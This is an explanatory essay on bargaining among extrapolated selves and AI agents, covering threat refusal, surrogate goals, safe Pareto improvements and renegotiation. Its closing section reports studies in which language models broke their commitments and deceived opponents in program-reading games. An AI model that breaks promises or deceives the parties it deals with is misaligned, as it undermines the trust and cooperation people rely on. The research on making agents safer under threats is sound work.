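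Even purely defensive commitments can clash. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand for more than the Nash solution gives as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. The two solutions agree in the simple division problem discussed earlier but differ in some other bargains, and the AIs end up at war.

Kokotajlo later wrote that agents worth calling rational would probably handle these situations better than people do, but he still considered the problem a high priority. Wei Dai, who had worked on it on and off since 2009, was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He thought it plausible that everyone would just try to win the race by being as clever as they could.

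### Telling threats from sincere wishes

Anyone who refuses threats has to decide what counts as one. If A sincerely prefers a clash to sharing, B's refusal cannot deter A, so B loses 1 and gains nothing. But if B always yields to people who sincerely prefer a clash, A has a reason to rewrite their own values so that they do too.

The posts on bargaining solutions suggest distinguishing opponents who never had another option from those who did. If a driver's car never had a steering wheel, through no fault of the driver, any sensible opponent will swerve. The posts similarly favor paying a lot of money to someone whom nature had locked into casting a torture curse, but not necessarily to someone who had any other option. By this standard, Nora should make concessions to the Paul who nursed their mother, since he would feel the same even if nobody ever gave way to such feelings, but she should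 refuse the Paul who spent the winter with the old letters.

If Nora refuses and Paul can no longer undo his resentment, they will both lose most of the house's value, and she would have been better off with a quarter. An updateless Nora refuses anyway because, if Paul had known that she would, he would probably never have opened the letters. But she has to be right about where his resentment came from. If she mistakes a genuine conviction for a tactical one, they both take that loss without her having deterred anyone.

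Kokotajlo suggested that an agent could have a built-in detector for exploitation and refuse whatever set it off. He added that opponents would then look for forms of exploitation the detector missed. An extrapolated self trying to get past Nora's detector would look for a stance with a respectable history, such as a principle it already half believed.

Refusing threats also doesn't weaken Cederborg's fanatics, who want heretics punished whether or not anyone gives in to them. Even if every other self refused all threats, the fanatics would have just as much power under a lottery baseline.

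### Rules that yield on someone's behalf

A policy of refusal helps only if the aggregation rule takes it into account. Under the Nash rule, A still gets 0.8 of the resource with a threshold of 0.6, even if B has resolved never to reward such tactics. The AI considers only how much each of them values each share and doesn't ask B to agree, so B has no opportunity to refuse.

B could build the refusal into their values by coming to see any share below a half as worse than no deal. If A foresaw this, a threshold of 0.6 would no longer appeal to A, because both would get nothing. But B would then have an extreme stance too, and would get nothing when dividing a resource with someone who had a genuine threshold of 0.6. B would do better to object only to small shares that result from someone else's tactics. An AI that describes outcomes only by who gets what could not take that objection into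 account.

When the AI adds up utilities, the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's agreement. Ann's cultivated taste for a single option therefore gives her the same extra influence even if Ben disapproves of how she acquired it.

In Parliamentarian CEV, the delegates negotiate, so they can refuse a threat. Refusing would be safe, since they could outvote the 1 per cent who threatened hell, but they think it is dangerous because they falsely believe that a lottery decides the outcome. This belief protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also makes it harder for the delegates to resist threats.

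### What failed threats could cost

Even if refusing to give in to threats deterred almost everyone from making them, the few that were carried out could do enormous damage. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines this risk in bargains over the long-term future between groups with different moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill see great potential in such bargains. For example, one group could turn the Milky Way into a fairly conventional utopia while another did as it liked with every other reachable galaxy, and both could get nearly everything they wanted.

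Threats could undo these gains. In the essay's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not Bob complies, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

Suppose that people spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats and the rest on the best possible things. If bad things count w times as much as good ones, the value of the future, as a fraction of the best possible, is

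0.99 − 0.01w

The threats reduce the value of the future by only 2 percentage points if good and bad count equally, but they make the future worse than nothing if bad things count 100 times as much. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, tentatively gives things like suffering about 4 to 10 times the weight of things like happiness. At those weights, the future would keep 89 to 95 per cent of its value.

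Successful threats would also do harm. People with the best moral views may be the least willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that such a system would last, because existing laws on blackmail and duress do not draw a clear enough line. They admit they have not studied threats in much depth, and do not estimate how often threats would fail.

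### Making failed threats less harmful

Since bargaining will sometimes fail, another approach is to make failure less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. For example, two countries that would have fought over a territory could instead assign it by lottery, with each country's chance of getting it equal to its chance of winning the war.

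A surrogate goal can have a similar effect for a party that might face threats. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished 2016 work by Caspar Oesterheld. Suppose the 99 per cent who fear hell came to dread a galaxy full of grey cubes just as much. Someone who wanted concessions from them could then threaten to make cubes instead. If the 99 per cent refused and the threatener won the lottery, the galaxy would be wasted but no one would be tortured.

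Carrying out the substitute threat has to be about as bad for the threatener as carrying out the original. The altruists would mind making cubes far less than creating hell. If threatening to make cubes won the same concessions, the altruists would benefit from making the threat even if the others refused 97 times out of 100.

The parties can also agree in advance to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two agents deciding what values to give a successor AI, much as the delegates do in Parliamentarian CEV. One demands half the influence over its values. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. These demands are incompatible, so the device goes off. With renegotiation, both agents make the same demands, but if talks fail, each proposes that they fight for control without any doomsday devices. If their proposals match, they do that instead of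 setting off the device.

The parties would all be better off if they all did this, but each also needs its own reason to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who submit programs that can read one another's code before acting. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, each player does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate up to a guaranteed minimum, which is the lowest payoff that player could get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

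In the game of chicken above, this minimum is 1 for each player, so a clash would leave both with 1 instead of 0. If a clash meant hell, they would get 1 instead of −100. But when two people divide one unit, the efficient outcomes include giving one of them everything and the other nothing. The guaranteed minimum is then 0, the same as if they reach no deal. Renegotiation therefore protects people much better against threats of hell than against stubborn demands for a larger share.

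The players must choose their programs independently and be able to verify how the other programs would have behaved in different circumstances. Each must also believe that the others will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and his co-authors think punishment implausible because the punisher would gain nothing by it. However, the Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three worked, now says that one of the paper's algorithms needs revision. That algorithm offers the guaranteed minimum unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder.

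Extrapolated selves might satisfy these conditions better than most agents, since an AI could show each of them how the others would behave and have them all choose at once. But agents who expect failed bargaining to be harmless may demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to take part only if doing so does not lead the others to raise their demands. Even then, safe Pareto improvements of this kind are designed to leave everyone's bargaining power unchanged, so a self that would have gained by adopting an extreme stance would still gain by it.

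### Experiments with AI agents

Binding commitments can also help people cooperate. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that when two players would each do best to betray the other, cooperation becomes stable if both commit to cooperating on condition that the other does too. Researchers cannot test this on extrapolated selves, but they have begun to study how language models handle commitments and threats.

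Language models often break promises that do not bind them. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often models broke their commitments over ten rounds of several games. In a game about contributing to a common fund, a GPT model broke its commitments 97 per cent of the time in the first round and 5 per cent in the last. In a game where someone has to volunteer for a task, its rate rose from 10 to 33 per cent. The average rates in that game were 29 per cent for GPT, 62 per cent for Claude and 66 per cent for Llama. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), models also readily broke public promises when this served their interests, although researchers had assigned them those promises. These results suggest that promises alone would not make threats credible. However, they are weak evidence about extrapolated selves, who could make commitments that they had no power to break.

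Games in which players can read each other's programs are a closer parallel. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied language models in such games and observed both cooperation and deception. Transparency therefore did not make the models reliably cooperative. However, an AI that reads values directly would leave less room for deception than a program written for an opponent to read.

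In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give models a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a model's user, for example by saying they will spend $100 on negative advertising unless the user leaves a market. Each scenario had a second version with a harmless threat that would cost the threatener the same amount, such as burning $100. They wanted the model to be as likely to give in to the harmless threat as to the harmful one.

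Simply instructing the model to do this worked much less well than two other methods. The first was to train the model further on suitable examples, which the researchers did with GPT-3.5, now several generations old. The second had three steps: the model recognized a harmless threat, translated it into the corresponding harmful one, and then responded to the translation without seeing the original. Both worked about equally well, but the three-step method had fewer side effects on the model's other behaviour.

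The researchers kept the steps separate partly because a model that knew the threat was harmless might be less inclined to give in. An extrapolated self could have the same difficulty if it merely resolved to treat grey cubes as if they were as bad as hell. If it could rewrite its values, it could come to sincerely dread the cubes, and an AI that reads values could confirm this to everyone else. But the threats in the experiment were fixed in advance, so no threatener could respond to what the model cared about. The results show that a model can learn to treat two threats alike, which surrogate goals require. They don't show that threateners would switch to the harmless threat.
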